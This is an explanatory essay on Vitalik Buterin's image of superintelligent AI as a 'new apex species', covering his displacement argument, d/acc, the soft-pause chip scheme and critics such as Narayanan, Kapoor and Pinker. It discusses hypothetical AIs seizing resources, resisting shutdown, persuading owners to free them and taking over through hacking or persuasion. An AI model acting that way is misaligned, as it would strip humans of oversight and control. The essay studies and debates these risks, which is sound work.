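# "New apex species": Vitalik Buterin's image of superintelligence displacing humanity

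## What Buterin wrote and what the phrase claims

In November 2023, Vitalik Buterin wrote that artificial intelligence might become "the new apex species on the planet." The phrase adapts a term from ecology, where an apex predator is an animal that no other animal hunts. Buterin applies it to the position humans now hold as the most capable and dominant beings on Earth. He worries that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field of thought, would take that position and that humans could not win it back.

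Buterin is a Russian-Canadian programmer, born in 1994, who co-founded Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single company or government runs it.

Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, joined a debate that had begun about six weeks earlier. In October 2023 the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published a "techno-optimist manifesto", in which he called for new enthusiasm about technology, trusted markets to build it, and rejected what he saw as an ideology of stagnation. A movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was pressing for the fastest possible development of technology, including AI. Then in November the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but reversed the decision within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Much of the argument over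 his dismissal was about whether OpenAI was moving too fast towards superintelligence.

Buterin largely agrees with Andreessen about technology in general. He points to a century of rising life expectancy, in which two world wars and the Great Leap Forward are only dents in the curve, and concludes that even a decade of delay does great harm. He departs from that view "with a heavy heart". In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he described his drawing of his position. A boy on a road has a bear behind him and a fork in front, with a bright castle down one branch and a dark one down the other. Both standing still and taking the wrong branch are fatal. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, remarked that both Andreessen and a well-known account devoted to the dangers of AI had shared the essay with approval. Fortune (2023) attributed some of the essay's appeal to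 its tone, since Buterin showed no contempt for people who disagreed with him.

### The passage and its two classes

Buterin writes that people who dismiss worries about AI tend to see it as "just another technology", like social media, encryption, contraception, telephones, airplanes, guns, the printing press and the wheel. He acknowledges that those inventions transformed cultures, shifted power and harmed people who depended on the old order, and that many people fought them. On balance, though, he thinks the pessimists "have invariably turned out wrong". Someone who puts AI in this category therefore has some reason to expect that today's alarm will look as foolish as the earlier ones.

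Buterin then proposes another category for AI. He writes that it is "a new type of mind that is rapidly gaining in intelligence", with a serious chance of surpassing people mentally and "becoming the new apex species on the planet". He suggests that only a few other events might belong in this category: the origin of life, multicellular organisms surpassing single-celled ones, humans surpassing monkeys, and "perhaps" the Industrial Revolution, when machines overtook people in physical strength.

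Forecasters call this a choice of reference class, meaning the group of past cases used to estimate how a new case will go. The printing press belongs to a long series of cases that mostly went well. The smaller class has only four members, one of them doubtful, which is too few for statistics, so it can't support a forecast of disaster. It does remove the reassurance of the first class, and Buterin claims little more than that when he says that we are now on "much less well-trodden ground". The examples also concern rank more than survival, since monkeys and single-celled organisms are still here.

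### From a smarter mind to a displaced humanity

To get from the comparison to a danger, Buterin needs an argument, and he takes one over from earlier writing on AI safety. He does not number its steps. Filled in where he leaves something unspoken, they run as follows:

1. AI is gaining in intelligence and may come to exceed humans in every mental faculty.
2. Such an AI would be an agent, with goals of its own and the ability to choose steps that serve them.
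3. For a very wide range of goals, two steps help: consuming resources and ensuring one's own safety.
4. Humans are in the way of both. They live on a planet full of resources, and they are a predictable threat to the AI's safety.
5. Nobody knows how to give an AI the goal of loving and protecting humans in a form that survives its first unexpected situation.
6. In a conflict, the more capable side prevails.
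7. So a superintelligent AI may well displace humanity, and perhaps destroy it.

Premise 3 is the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. An AI set to prove theorems and an AI set to raise a company's profits have unrelated goals, but both do better with more computers and electricity, and both fail if an operator switches them off. In this argument, an AI can be dangerous without hating people. Premise 5 concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI's aims and behaviour match what people intend or value.

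By calling AI a "species", Buterin assumes premise 2. Unlike a printing press, the members of a species seek to survive and spread whether or not that suits anyone else. He doesn't defend this premise separately at this point, and a reader who thinks of AI as a very powerful tool will disagree with it. The word "apex" adds premise 6, that the top place goes to the most capable. The word "species" doesn't establish premise 5, however. Dogs are closely related to wolves, and people have bred dogs to be good company, so even a reader who accepts that AI is something like a species still needs a reason to think that humans could not shape its character. Buterin gives his reason in one sentence, the one about unexpected situations.

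Others had used the image before Buterin. In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell described the "gorilla problem". Gorillas' survival now depends on human decisions, and Russell asks whether people could keep their own autonomy beside machines more intelligent than they are. In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo set out a "second species argument" and explicitly stated a premise that is implicit in Buterin's wording, that the AIs would be autonomous agents with large-scale goals.

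People who accept the outline of this chain of reasoning differ widely on how strong it is. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of these dangers, expects "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Buterin is much less sure. He calls the argument "a speculative hypothesis" and advises wariness towards any story with many steps, but he says the arguments have survived more than a decade of scrutiny, which makes it "worth worrying at least a little bit".

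### Extinction

The first outcome Buterin fears is that AI kills everyone, which he acknowledges is an extreme claim. In his view, even the worst case of climate change, an artificial pandemic or a nuclear war would leave islands of civilization from which survivors could rebuild. A superintelligent AI that turned against humanity might leave none, because it could search for the survivors. "Even Mars may not be safe", he adds, which qualifies his later recommendation of settlements on other planets as insurance against catastrophes on Earth.

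Buterin's fear of extinction depends on every premise in the list. If premise 5 is false, and engineers do find a way to make an AI care for people, extinction no longer follows. His other two fears do not depend on premise 5 in the same way.

### Humans as pets

Buterin's concern applies even if the AIs are kind. He asked around for any depiction, in science fiction or elsewhere, of a future with superintelligent AI in which one would want to live. By far the most common answer was the Culture, the interstellar civilization in Iain Banks's novels. Its people are healthy and comfortable, mostly choose to live for about 400 years, and get on well with the superintelligent AIs, called Minds, that share their world. Buterin objects that the Minds run everything. When a human in the books seems to do something important, a Mind has usually arranged it, and he quotes the critic Gavin Leech, who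 says that a machine could do almost anything the humans take on better than they can. Buterin doubts that there can be a friendly world under superintelligent AI "where humans are anything other than pets", by which he means people who live well but decide nothing important.

In plenty of fiction, humans stay in charge of highly capable machines. In *Star Trek*, for example, the ship's computer takes orders from an ordinary human crew. Buterin regards this arrangement as an unstable equilibrium that would last a decade at best, before the starships run themselves and no longer need wide corridors, artificial gravity and heating.

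One reason is competition. A human commander would be less intelligent than the machine and have less information, so each human decision would make the whole system slower or worse. Wherever civilizations compete, those that leave the decisions to machines would outperform those in which humans insist on control. The other reason is that the machines might persuade humans to free them. Buterin asks whether you, if you were legally the slave of an eight-year-old child and had enough time to talk, could persuade the child to sign a paper setting you free. He says he has not run the experiment, but his instinctive answer is "a strong yes".

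The two reasons are not equally strong. The slave in the analogy wants to be free, but premises 2 and 5 concern whether an AI would want anything similar. A machine that wished only to serve would have no reason to try to influence the child. Competition operates even if every AI obeys its owner perfectly, because owners who hand over their decisions beat owners who do not. But it requires rivals, and an agreement that bound all of them to keep humans in charge would remove the pressure. Buterin thinks such control would fail, and he calls the pet's life "an attractor that is very hard to escape".

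By late 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had expressed a version of this view. Giella (2026) reported in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that Wang found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control beside a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Wang did not treat this loss of control as settled, and urged companies to leave what he called the default path.

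### A regime that never ends

In the remaining outcome, a few humans keep control over everyone else. Buterin uses the Chinese proverb "the sky is high, the emperor is far away" to argue that even the most despotic governments of the past had limited reach and attention. They relied on local agents, who diluted their will, and opponents could always find somewhere to hide and regroup. Modern transport extended governments' reach, and he counts the totalitarian empires of the 1940s among the results. AI could now remove the limit on attention. He notes that OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees. Similar automation might let a political elite of 500 people, "or even a 5-person board", hold down a whole country, using cameras to collect information and AI to interpret it.

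Rulers have also always needed other people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Buterin credits such refusals with preventing nuclear wars, opening the Berlin Wall and saving lives during the Holocaust. A robot army would have no one who could refuse. He imagines a dictator who gets drunk at ten in the evening, loses his temper at strangers on Twitter at eleven, and sends an invasion fleet over the border before midnight. With nowhere out of its reach and no soldiers who might refuse, a totalitarian regime could stay "locked in" forever.

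In this outcome, the AI can remain a tool with no goals of its own, and premises 2 to 5 can all be false. "Apex species" is therefore the wrong name for it, because the rulers are human. Buterin has kept returning to this outcome. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) attacks the idea that well-meaning AI companies should race to reach dangerous capabilities before anyone else. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he warns in that essay that a narrow coalition of corporate leaders, policymakers and national authorities could come to govern advanced AI.

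Writers on AI risk often use "permanent disempowerment" for futures in which people survive but have no say. The term is a convenient summary of both life as pets and the permanent regime, but Buterin doesn't use it in the 2023 essay. He writes there of "traps from which we cannot escape", and in a later post quoted by Bitcoinist, of "an irreversible trap". The term also obscures the fact that a handful of people hold all the power under the permanent regime, whereas no human has any if people live as pets.

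### How he restated the choice

Buterin put the question more sharply in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said AI could be seen as part of a 500-year run of inventions like the printing press, or as part of a much rarer pattern in which a new species replaces less intelligent or less powerful ones, often unkindly. "Is AI the next big tool or is AI the alternative to man?" he asked. Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested it might be both. Buterin agreed, and conceded that so far AI had "absolutely been a tool". But he argued from the trend that machines were acquiring, one after another, the abilities people had named as the mark of humanity. He thought it reasonable to say that AI had passed the Turing test, which asks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, in 2022 or 2023.

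In November 2026 he divided opinion along similar lines. One school, Buterin writes, expects AI to keep improving without yet replacing everything that people do, which would make it "only" a revolution on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or the internet. The other thinks that superintelligent AI with the power to destroy the world may be less than three years away. In 2023 he had treated the Industrial Revolution as a possible member of the small, alarming class, but here he uses it to show the scale of the milder prospect. He says he has medium confidence in his views and thinks anyone with more confidence than that is "totally crazy".

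### The numbers

On the day he published *My techno-optimism*, Buterin put his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, at about 10%. The figure covered only existential risk, the first of the three outcomes he feared. In the 2024 interview he lowered it to 9 or perhaps 8%, mainly because AI had advanced less between March 2023 and March 2024 than in the year before. He thought the earlier leap might have come from the one-time discovery that spending vastly more on training was worthwhile. He also mentioned the theory that companies had grown more careful, though it did not convince him, and he was glad that the public now knew about the risk.

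The slowdown did not last. In an August 2025 debate with Liron Shapira, a podcast host who considers doom likely, Buterin put the probability of doom at 12%. By November 2026 he was saying that AI had gone from chatbots to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers for a century and a half, in the two years since 2024.

In 2023 he had also relied on a survey of machine learning researchers from the previous year. As he read it, they gave on average a 5 to 10% chance that AI "will literally kill us all", which he compared to a person's chance of dying from injuries and other non-biological causes. A successor survey in the autumn of 2023 superseded it, covering 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Asked about human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within a hundred years, those who answered gave a median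 of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high estimates. Because the question combined extinction with disempowerment, the result doesn't show how likely respondents thought each was. The survey also predates the advances of 2025 and 2026.

Individual estimates also vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10 to 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and 10 to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton says that anyone who offers such a figure "is really just making a wild guess". The same caution applies to Buterin's estimates, and their shift from 10% to 8% and then up to 12% shows little more than the direction of his thinking.

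Wiblin, whose own estimate was also near 10%, called that figure almost the most inconvenient possible because it leaves the right policy unclear. He argued that the benefits of faster AI would outweigh a one-in-a-thousand danger, but that carrying on would be crazy if the danger were one in two. Buterin agreed and compared the problem to COVID. He said everyone would have agreed to close everything down in January and February if the disease had killed 45% of those who caught it, and nobody would have cared if it had been no worse than flu.

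## How the image fits defensive acceleration

Buterin's default view is that slowing technology down leads to deaths. In the 2023 essay, he complains that medical regulators and ethicists focus on the twenty people who die in a failed experiment and overlook the 200,000 who die because a treatment came late. His examples include the slow approval of COVID tests and malaria vaccines. He also thinks fear of progress has done direct harm. He partly blames China's one-child policy and mass forced sterilizations in India on the 1970s "limits to growth" thesis, which predicted that rising population and industry would exhaust the Earth's resources. He therefore sympathizes with much of e/acc and starts out "very uneasy" about any argument for a slowdown.

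The apex-species image gives Buterin a reason to treat AI as an exception. He observes that one generation of technology often causes a problem that the next one fixes, as long as people decide to fix it. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels improved because worry about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on them. This pattern holds only if the people harmed by the first version can still build the second. Londoners could clean their air after the Great Smog of 1952, but humans displaced by a superintelligence could not go back and build it differently. Buterin doesn't put the argument in quite this form, but it is the best case for treating AI separately, and it has force even if the probability of doom is near his own estimate of 10%. Humanity can recover from a delay, despite the serious harm it would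 do, but perhaps not from losing control. The exception is also narrow, since it leaves the case for faster vaccines and cheaper energy unchanged.

### Defence in four fields

Buterin calls his programme d/acc, where the d stands for defence, decentralization, democracy and differential. He wants to speed up technologies that make protecting people easier than attacking them, without giving more power to a central authority. He had seen "far too many plans to save the world" that give a small group extreme and opaque power in the hope that the group will use it well. A then-recent example was the OpenAI board, whose five members had dismissed Altman based on secret information.

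Buterin's model is Switzerland, where the cantons hold much of the power, referendums settle major questions and many residents don't know who the president is. He thinks the country could sustain such loose government partly because its mountains made it hard to invade. He contrasts it with the Eurasian steppe, where riders could attack from any direction. When attack is easy, people fight until the strongest rules, or they accept a protector who then stays in power. Small communities can refuse both if they can defend themselves easily. Technology could give everyone the kind of protection the Alps gave the Swiss. These examples are hand-picked, and Buterin grants that Swiss political skill also helped, but the mechanism is plausible without them.

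Buterin's second argument comes from experience. Gitcoin, a programme that funds projects around Ethereum, let people signal which projects they valued. Buterin proposed letting them also pay to take money away from projects they thought harmful, and "lots of people hated it". He concluded that communities are bad at deciding together whom to punish, and that it is often better to make attacks fail. For example, faster vaccines give a society less reason to punish people who spread a disease.

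Buterin divides defence into four fields, two in the world of atoms and two in the world of bits:

- Physical defence includes armour and missile shields, but he thinks resilient infrastructure is more underrated. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine connected during the Russian invasion.
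- Biological defence covers pandemics, natural or engineered. One technology is air filtering. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined a plague that kills 45% of those infected, each of whom infects 18 others. If filters or ultraviolet light cleared the air in a room in about a minute instead of an hour, he thought the 18 might fall to nine or fewer before anyone changed their behaviour.
- Cyber defence deals with attacks where any reasonable person can tell who the attacker is. Here he favours zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving one fact while revealing nothing else. A passport holder could prove to a website that she is a unique citizen of her country without disclosing which citizen.
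- Information defence deals with scams and falsehoods, where people disagree about who is attacking whom. His favourite example is Community Notes on the social network X. Users attach corrections to posts, and an algorithm displays the ones that win approval across the political spectrum.

Buterin has put money into defensive acceleration. In 2021 he gave a large number of Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency, to an Indian COVID relief group. He expected the group to raise at most $25 million from the coins, but it raised about $470 million. Part of that went to Balvi, a fund for open-source work on airborne disease.

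The principle behind d/acc, that societies should build protective technologies before dangerous ones, is older than d/acc. Effective altruists, who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, call it differential technology development. Buterin tells them that d/acc rebrands their idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

It is hard to sort technologies into defensive and offensive ones. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) admired the essay but pointed out that many nuclear powers describe their weapons as defensive. Even a vaccine can be used to kill if a group withholds it from others. Buterin accepts that some cases will be unclear and compares defence to "freedom", a word people find useful although they disagree about exactly what it covers. This is a fair answer for air filters but a weaker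 one for AI, which can find software flaws for people who will patch them or for people who will exploit them.

Nielsen also asked who would pay for safety. It is a public good, so everyone benefits from it and few people can charge for it. By his account, the makers of the COVID vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Buterin later offered a partial answer called deep funding, which could divide a fund sensibly but would not raise the money for it. Jurors compare two projects at a time, because people are poor at judging absolute value. In one well-known study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. AI models then extend the jurors' comparisons to thousands of other projects, and the models whose results best match the jurors' judgments get the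 most weight.

After going through the four fields, Buterin writes that they do "not yet address the big elephant in the room: superintelligent AI". This is easy to miss because people often present d/acc as his answer to AI risk. He says the philosophy holds up even if fears about AI prove largely unfounded. Clean air and secure computers are worth having whether AI turns out to be a tool or a new apex species. The image justifies treating AI as an exception, but in 2023 the four fields did not yet include a way to deal with it.

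Nielsen's main worry was that d/acc has no method for avoiding the discovery of "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilization and would be trivial to make once someone knew how. If any exist, he thought, leaving them undiscovered would be the only sensible way to govern them.

### Why not one world body?

Many people who fear superintelligence would have a single institution build it. One proposal, the "multinational AGI consortium" or MAGIC, would pool advanced AI development in an international body. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of work.) Buterin argues that a successful consortium would naturally become a minimal world government. A variant called the "pivotal act" would have an AI do one thing that makes the world safer and then stop. In the interview, he gave the example of an AI that completes the whole d/acc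 programme and burns every chip factory to gain a couple more decades.

He objects that people don't trust anyone with such power. He ran polls on three platforms about three kinds of monopolist: a corporation, a government and a multinational body. Each poll asked whether respondents would rather see AI monopolized by one such body with a ten-year head start or delayed by ten years for everyone. Delay won all nine polls, seven by at least two to one.

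The samples were small, as Buterin says. Nielsen pointed out a bigger flaw. The respondents were largely Buterin's followers, and people who follow the founder of Ethereum tend to want alternatives to state control. The uniform results can't correct for that bias. The polls also offered only two choices, so they don't measure how many people would have preferred to let development continue. They are decent evidence that a world AI body would face strong resistance from one influential group of technologists. The results were also awkward for Buterin, because his respondents were happy to accept the ten-year delay whose harm he had just called "incredibly high". He wondered whether an outright ban on the most advanced AI research, with open-source requirements for the AI that remained legal, might be more popular than licensing a few companies.

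Buterin is also dissatisfied with the opposite plan, polytheistic AI, in which many comparably strong AIs under different owners hold one another in check. He fears that they would not stay balanced.

### Merging with AI

Buterin prefers that humans become the superintelligence. He told 80,000 Hours that if superintelligence is going to run the world, the remaining question is whether it will be AI or human. Becoming the superintelligence would also spare people from living as pets of AI.

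Buterin's path starts with ordinary software. Most image generators produce a finished picture from a written request, but he wants tools that let an artist and an AI pass a draft back and forth. When he used AI to make a specific picture, he often needed twenty rounds of corrections. Sensors that track the eyes or read muscle signals at the wrist would come next, followed by brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals directly between a brain and a computer. He expects these to cut the time for an exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Biological enhancement of the brain could follow. People might eventually upload their minds, which would then run on computers and could be backed up.

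Buterin gives several reasons for thinking brain interfaces are safer than building separate AIs. He argues that someone will eventually build a superintelligence unless a world government watches every small group with a laptop, and that people typing on keyboards could not compete with it. Human feedback at each step of a decision would reduce the high-level planning the machine does alone, giving it fewer chances to act against human values. He also sees a political advantage in d/acc because it gives AI developers something to build, while the safety movement mostly tells them to stop. He hopes that a rich brain-interface industry would lobby against AI that is fully separate from humans.

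Wiblin called the idea "a false hope". He expected dangerous AI within five or ten years and brain-computer interfaces well after that. He also asked Buterin to imagine designing the fastest way to fly from New York to London. Nobody would build the machine around a bird, because the bird would slow it down. He argued that a human brain would likewise slow down any AI attached to it, and that the competition that pushes people to adopt AI would push them to discard the human part.

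Buterin answered that flight, unlike intelligence, is easy to specify. An engineer can describe flight as a mathematical problem with almost no knowledge of society. Success among people depends on politics, deception and detecting it, which evolution has prepared humans for. He also said that companies already build the aeroplane around a bird when they train AI on terabytes of human-made text and video.

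This reply answers the analogy well but the objection behind it poorly. Training transfers what people have already written and recorded, and the finished model keeps it without needing a living person. Buterin's point explains why AI might resemble humans for some time, but not why it would go on needing them. He partly concedes this when he asks what competition would do later, even if humans contribute something now. He brought up economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, which describes a society of uploaded minds that multiply until they have no slack left for leisure. Buterin fears that only minds with less and less consciousness could then pay for their own computing. He said his first instinct in that world might be to board a spacecraft and leave at 99% of the speed of light.

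Buterin also made the competitive argument himself, against the human crews of *Star Trek*, and it works just as well against the human half of a hybrid mind. Nielsen offers chess as a counterexample, since computers are vastly better than people and humans still hold the world championship. But the championship's rules exclude computers, and following those rules doesn't put anyone at risk of losing a war. Merging would need a similar worldwide rule that banned or held back AI without a human part. Wiblin called that "a heavy lift", and it would take much of the central enforcement that Buterin distrusts.

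Buterin said that his forecasts ranged from five to 500 years, and that work suited to each timeline was therefore worthwhile. He also said that people who want to delay AI must know what they would use the extra time for. Merging would then be a use for the delay, but somebody would still have to bring about the delay. Wiblin's objection has grown stronger since then, given the three-year forecasts Buterin described in November 2026.

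Wiblin also doubted the motive. He had enjoyed being a child, when adults he didn't understand kept him safe, and he could imagine being content that way again. Buterin replied that people worth ten million dollars often keep working when they could retire in luxury. Wiblin suspected that such people are overrepresented in the news and many others prefer a quiet life with their families. Neither had survey evidence, and Buterin agreed that the answer differs from person to person.

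Nielsen was more pessimistic than Buterin about who would hold power after a merger. Buterin wants open-source developers to lead on brain-computer interfaces so that no company controls what enters people's minds. Nielsen thinks open code would still leave most people dependent on the toolmakers, and more so as the tools become part of them. He wrote that he can in principle modify his open-source web browser, but in practice he has to use it as it is, because few people have the skill to change it and fewer have the time. A superintelligent assistant might rewrite software on request, but he expected that to return only some of the control, since knowing exactly what to ask for is a rare skill. A merged humanity could therefore escape rule by AI but still be ruled by a small class of its own members.

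### Liability and the soft pause

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, a follow-up published that January, calls the complaint about time the most compelling argument against his earlier essay. The argument is that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, accelerating good technology isn't enough and someone has to slow the dangerous kind. He admits that in 2023 he offered only "vague appeals" on that point, and asks what regulation he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence perhaps five years off.

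Buterin is wary of rules that fit only today's AI. SB-1047, a Californian bill debated in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. He also thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a superintelligence disaster, and governments tend to exempt their own militaries from the rules.

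His first proposal is legal liability, so that people harmed by an AI could sue. He would put it on users first, because they decide what an AI does. Users who might have to pay for damage would want AI that keeps responding to their instructions, which he likens to "mecha suits for the human mind", after the giant robots steered by a person inside. They would avoid what he calls "self-sustaining intelligent life". The apex-species image is directly relevant to this policy, since the rule is meant to discourage users from buying AI that amounts to a new species. Many users could not pay for a catastrophe, however, so he would also hold responsible the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. More unusually, he suggests liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a disaster, which would give hospitals, laboratories and data centres a reason to secure their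 machines.

Liability works for harms that leave victims who can sue, courts that can hear them and defendants who can pay. It can deter the smaller disasters that might precede one caused by superintelligence, but nobody can sue after extinction, and a company that expects to win control of the world has little reason to fear a fine. Buterin concedes that liability does nothing about militaries and others who are "above the law".

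If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would choose the soft pause. This is a mechanism that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. One version would operate as follows:

1. Manufacturers put a secure chip into every new piece of industrial AI hardware. Laptops and other consumer devices don't get one.
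2. Once a week, the chip checks for signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties.
3. If all three have signed, the hardware runs for another week. If any signature is missing, it stops.
4. The signatures name no particular device, so the three bodies must authorize all the machines or none.

The last feature is the cleverest because the signers would have no practical way to keep one country's machines running while stopping another's. Under an ordinary legal ban, a government could quietly exempt its army. Buterin prefers this equality to Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to win a decisive lead and then force limits on China. He also argues that the mechanism would place little burden on developers until an emergency.

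The scheme also creates the kind of mechanism he had warned about. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that once a way to pause AI existed, people would try to seize it for other ends, such as blocking the genetic enhancement of humans. The all-or-nothing rule makes favouritism harder. But because all three signatures are necessary, any one body could halt the world's industrial AI by withholding its signature, or could threaten to do so. The scheme depends on installing the chips years in advance, since hardware built without them would keep running, and on inspectors catching any state that makes its own chips.

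Coinlive reported that when a critic called the idea naive without military enforcement, Buterin agreed that the task was daunting. But he thought it less difficult than other ways to pause, because hardware would enforce the pause and governments would make the crucial decisions before the dangerous period began. He has kept to the proposal. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, Buterin answered that it would be better to build a "pause button" for later use than to slow AI now, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI*. A year later, EconoTimes reported, he argued for international oversight and cryptographic checks alongside open access to models.

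Buterin calls both liability and the soft pause "temporary stopgaps". He expects a laptop to match today's supercomputers in about five years, and the pause would not cover laptops. He returns to the defences from his 2023 essay for a more lasting solution, and asks how an AI would take over the world. It might hack computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another. Cyber, biological and information defence each counter one of these routes. This connects three of his four fields to superintelligence, which the first essay had not done.

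## Is AI a new species or another tool?

Buterin wants a way to pause AI, which he has never asked for with solar panels or vaccines, because he thinks AI may become a rival to humans. Many people who study AI disagree with him. Some expect it to remain a technology that people run, like power stations. Others accept that AI may replace humanity but don't think this would be a tragedy.

### AI as a normal technology

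The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is a tool. They object to visions of the future that treat AI as "akin to a separate species", which is very close to Buterin's image. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions determine how a technology affects the world, usually over decades, and that humans can stay in control of AI without a scientific breakthrough or drastic new policies. A normal technology can still have large effects, since they count electricity and the internet as examples.

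They expect the process to take decades because using an invention takes longer than making it. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many put one big motor where the steam engine had stood and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had given each machine its own motor, rearranged the factory floor and retrained the workers. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can kill people. American hospitals used a program that was supposed to predict sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, but it missed two-thirds of the cases when outside researchers tested it.

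Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power. People today have much the same brains as people 50,000 years ago, but they control far more of their surroundings because they have better tools and institutions. On this view, AI adds to the power of whoever uses it. After the Industrial Revolution, machines took over most heavy labour, and much human work became operating and supervising them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar change with AI, with more and more jobs consisting of telling it what to do and checking the results. Supervisors could use audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs, as engineers already do with other dangerous systems, without having to solve alignment first.

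This conflicts with Buterin's claim that those who leave decisions to machines will outperform those who insist on human control. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. The history of self-driving cars fits their argument. Uber sold its self-driving unit after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis after one of them dragged a woman along a street, while the more cautious Waymo expanded. But those accidents were public, and everybody knew whose cars had caused them. An army that removes human checks to fire sooner may win before anyone counts the errors. Buterin is also describing a later stage, when the machine makes fewer mistakes than its supervisor and the human check only makes things worse.

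Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will get that far ahead in some of the areas that matter most for control. For example, they predict that it won't be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Buterin predicted the opposite with his analogy of a slave who talks an eight-year-old owner into signing a release.

### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

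Others, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, accept that AI will become far smarter than people but deny that it would compete with them. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), Pinker complains that predictions of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Humans care about rank and territory because natural selection favoured ancestors who fought for them, and nobody has produced computers that way. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun write that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do".

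This is a good objection to the word "species", which suggests a creature with inherited appetites. It is a weaker objection to Buterin's argument, which relies on instrumental convergence and doesn't require an appetite for power. A chess program has no ambition, but it defends its king because it can't win otherwise. It is harmless because its goal concerns only the board, so it has no use for money or electricity. The danger therefore depends largely on whether companies will build AIs with goals broad and long-term enough for power to be useful.

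AI could also acquire human drives without evolving. Developers train language models on writing by people, who did evolve, and that writing is full of ambition, revenge and fear of death. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition between companies is also a kind of selection and may reward selfish AIs. That is less certain, because customers also influence which AIs succeed, and most want an assistant that follows instructions.

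The argument had become bitter by the autumn of 2026. Pinker wrote an open letter to the blogger Scott Alexander listing reasons why AI might not be so dangerous. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed to respond to the arguments but called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable".

In 2024 Buterin granted that AI had so far been a tool, and based his case on where it was heading. He told 80,000 Hours that future historians would probably date the start of a "roughly-human-level-AI era" to 2022 or 2023, and that the set of things AI can't do would keep shrinking. When Wiblin, the interviewer, added "Shrink to zero, perhaps", Buterin agreed. But this trend can't establish that AI will have aims of its own, because a machine could pass every test of ability that anyone has devised and still do only what its owner asks.

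### The comparison class, case by case

Buterin's historical comparisons are supposed to suggest what happens after one kind of being surpasses another. They suggest something milder than extinction.

The origin of life is the least useful of them. Before life there was only chemistry, so there was nobody to displace.

Single-celled organisms continued to thrive after multicellular life evolved. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018) that bacteria contain about 35 times as much carbon as all animals combined. Animals also depend on bacteria, for instance to digest food. If humans were as useful to superintelligent AIs as gut bacteria are to humans, they would have little to fear, but Buterin worries that the AIs would not need them.

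The case of monkeys supports Buterin's argument more than their survival alone suggests. Some macaques thrive in Asian cities, but Alejandro Estrada and colleagues found in *Impending extinction crisis of the world's primates* (2017) that about 60% of primate species were threatened with extinction, mainly because of farming, logging and hunting. People who clear a forest for cattle usually have nothing against the monkeys in it, and Buterin expects a superintelligence to endanger humans in the same way, without hostility.

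Buterin could have chosen a more alarming example, the Neanderthals. They lived much as early modern humans did, and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans' spread through Europe. Researchers still argue about how far modern humans were to blame. If competition was the cause, that would suggest a species is most endangered by a rival that needs the same things. AI needs land and energy, as humans do, but it doesn't need food or breathable air.

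The Industrial Revolution produced no new species. Machines became far stronger than people but stayed under human control, so the case supports Narayanan and Kapoor at least as well as it supports Buterin. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin recalls that people outside Europe suffered in the nineteenth century when they faced industrialized opponents without industry of their own. Their conquerors were other humans with better machines, so the example supports his fear of rule by a few people using AI more than his fear of AI itself.

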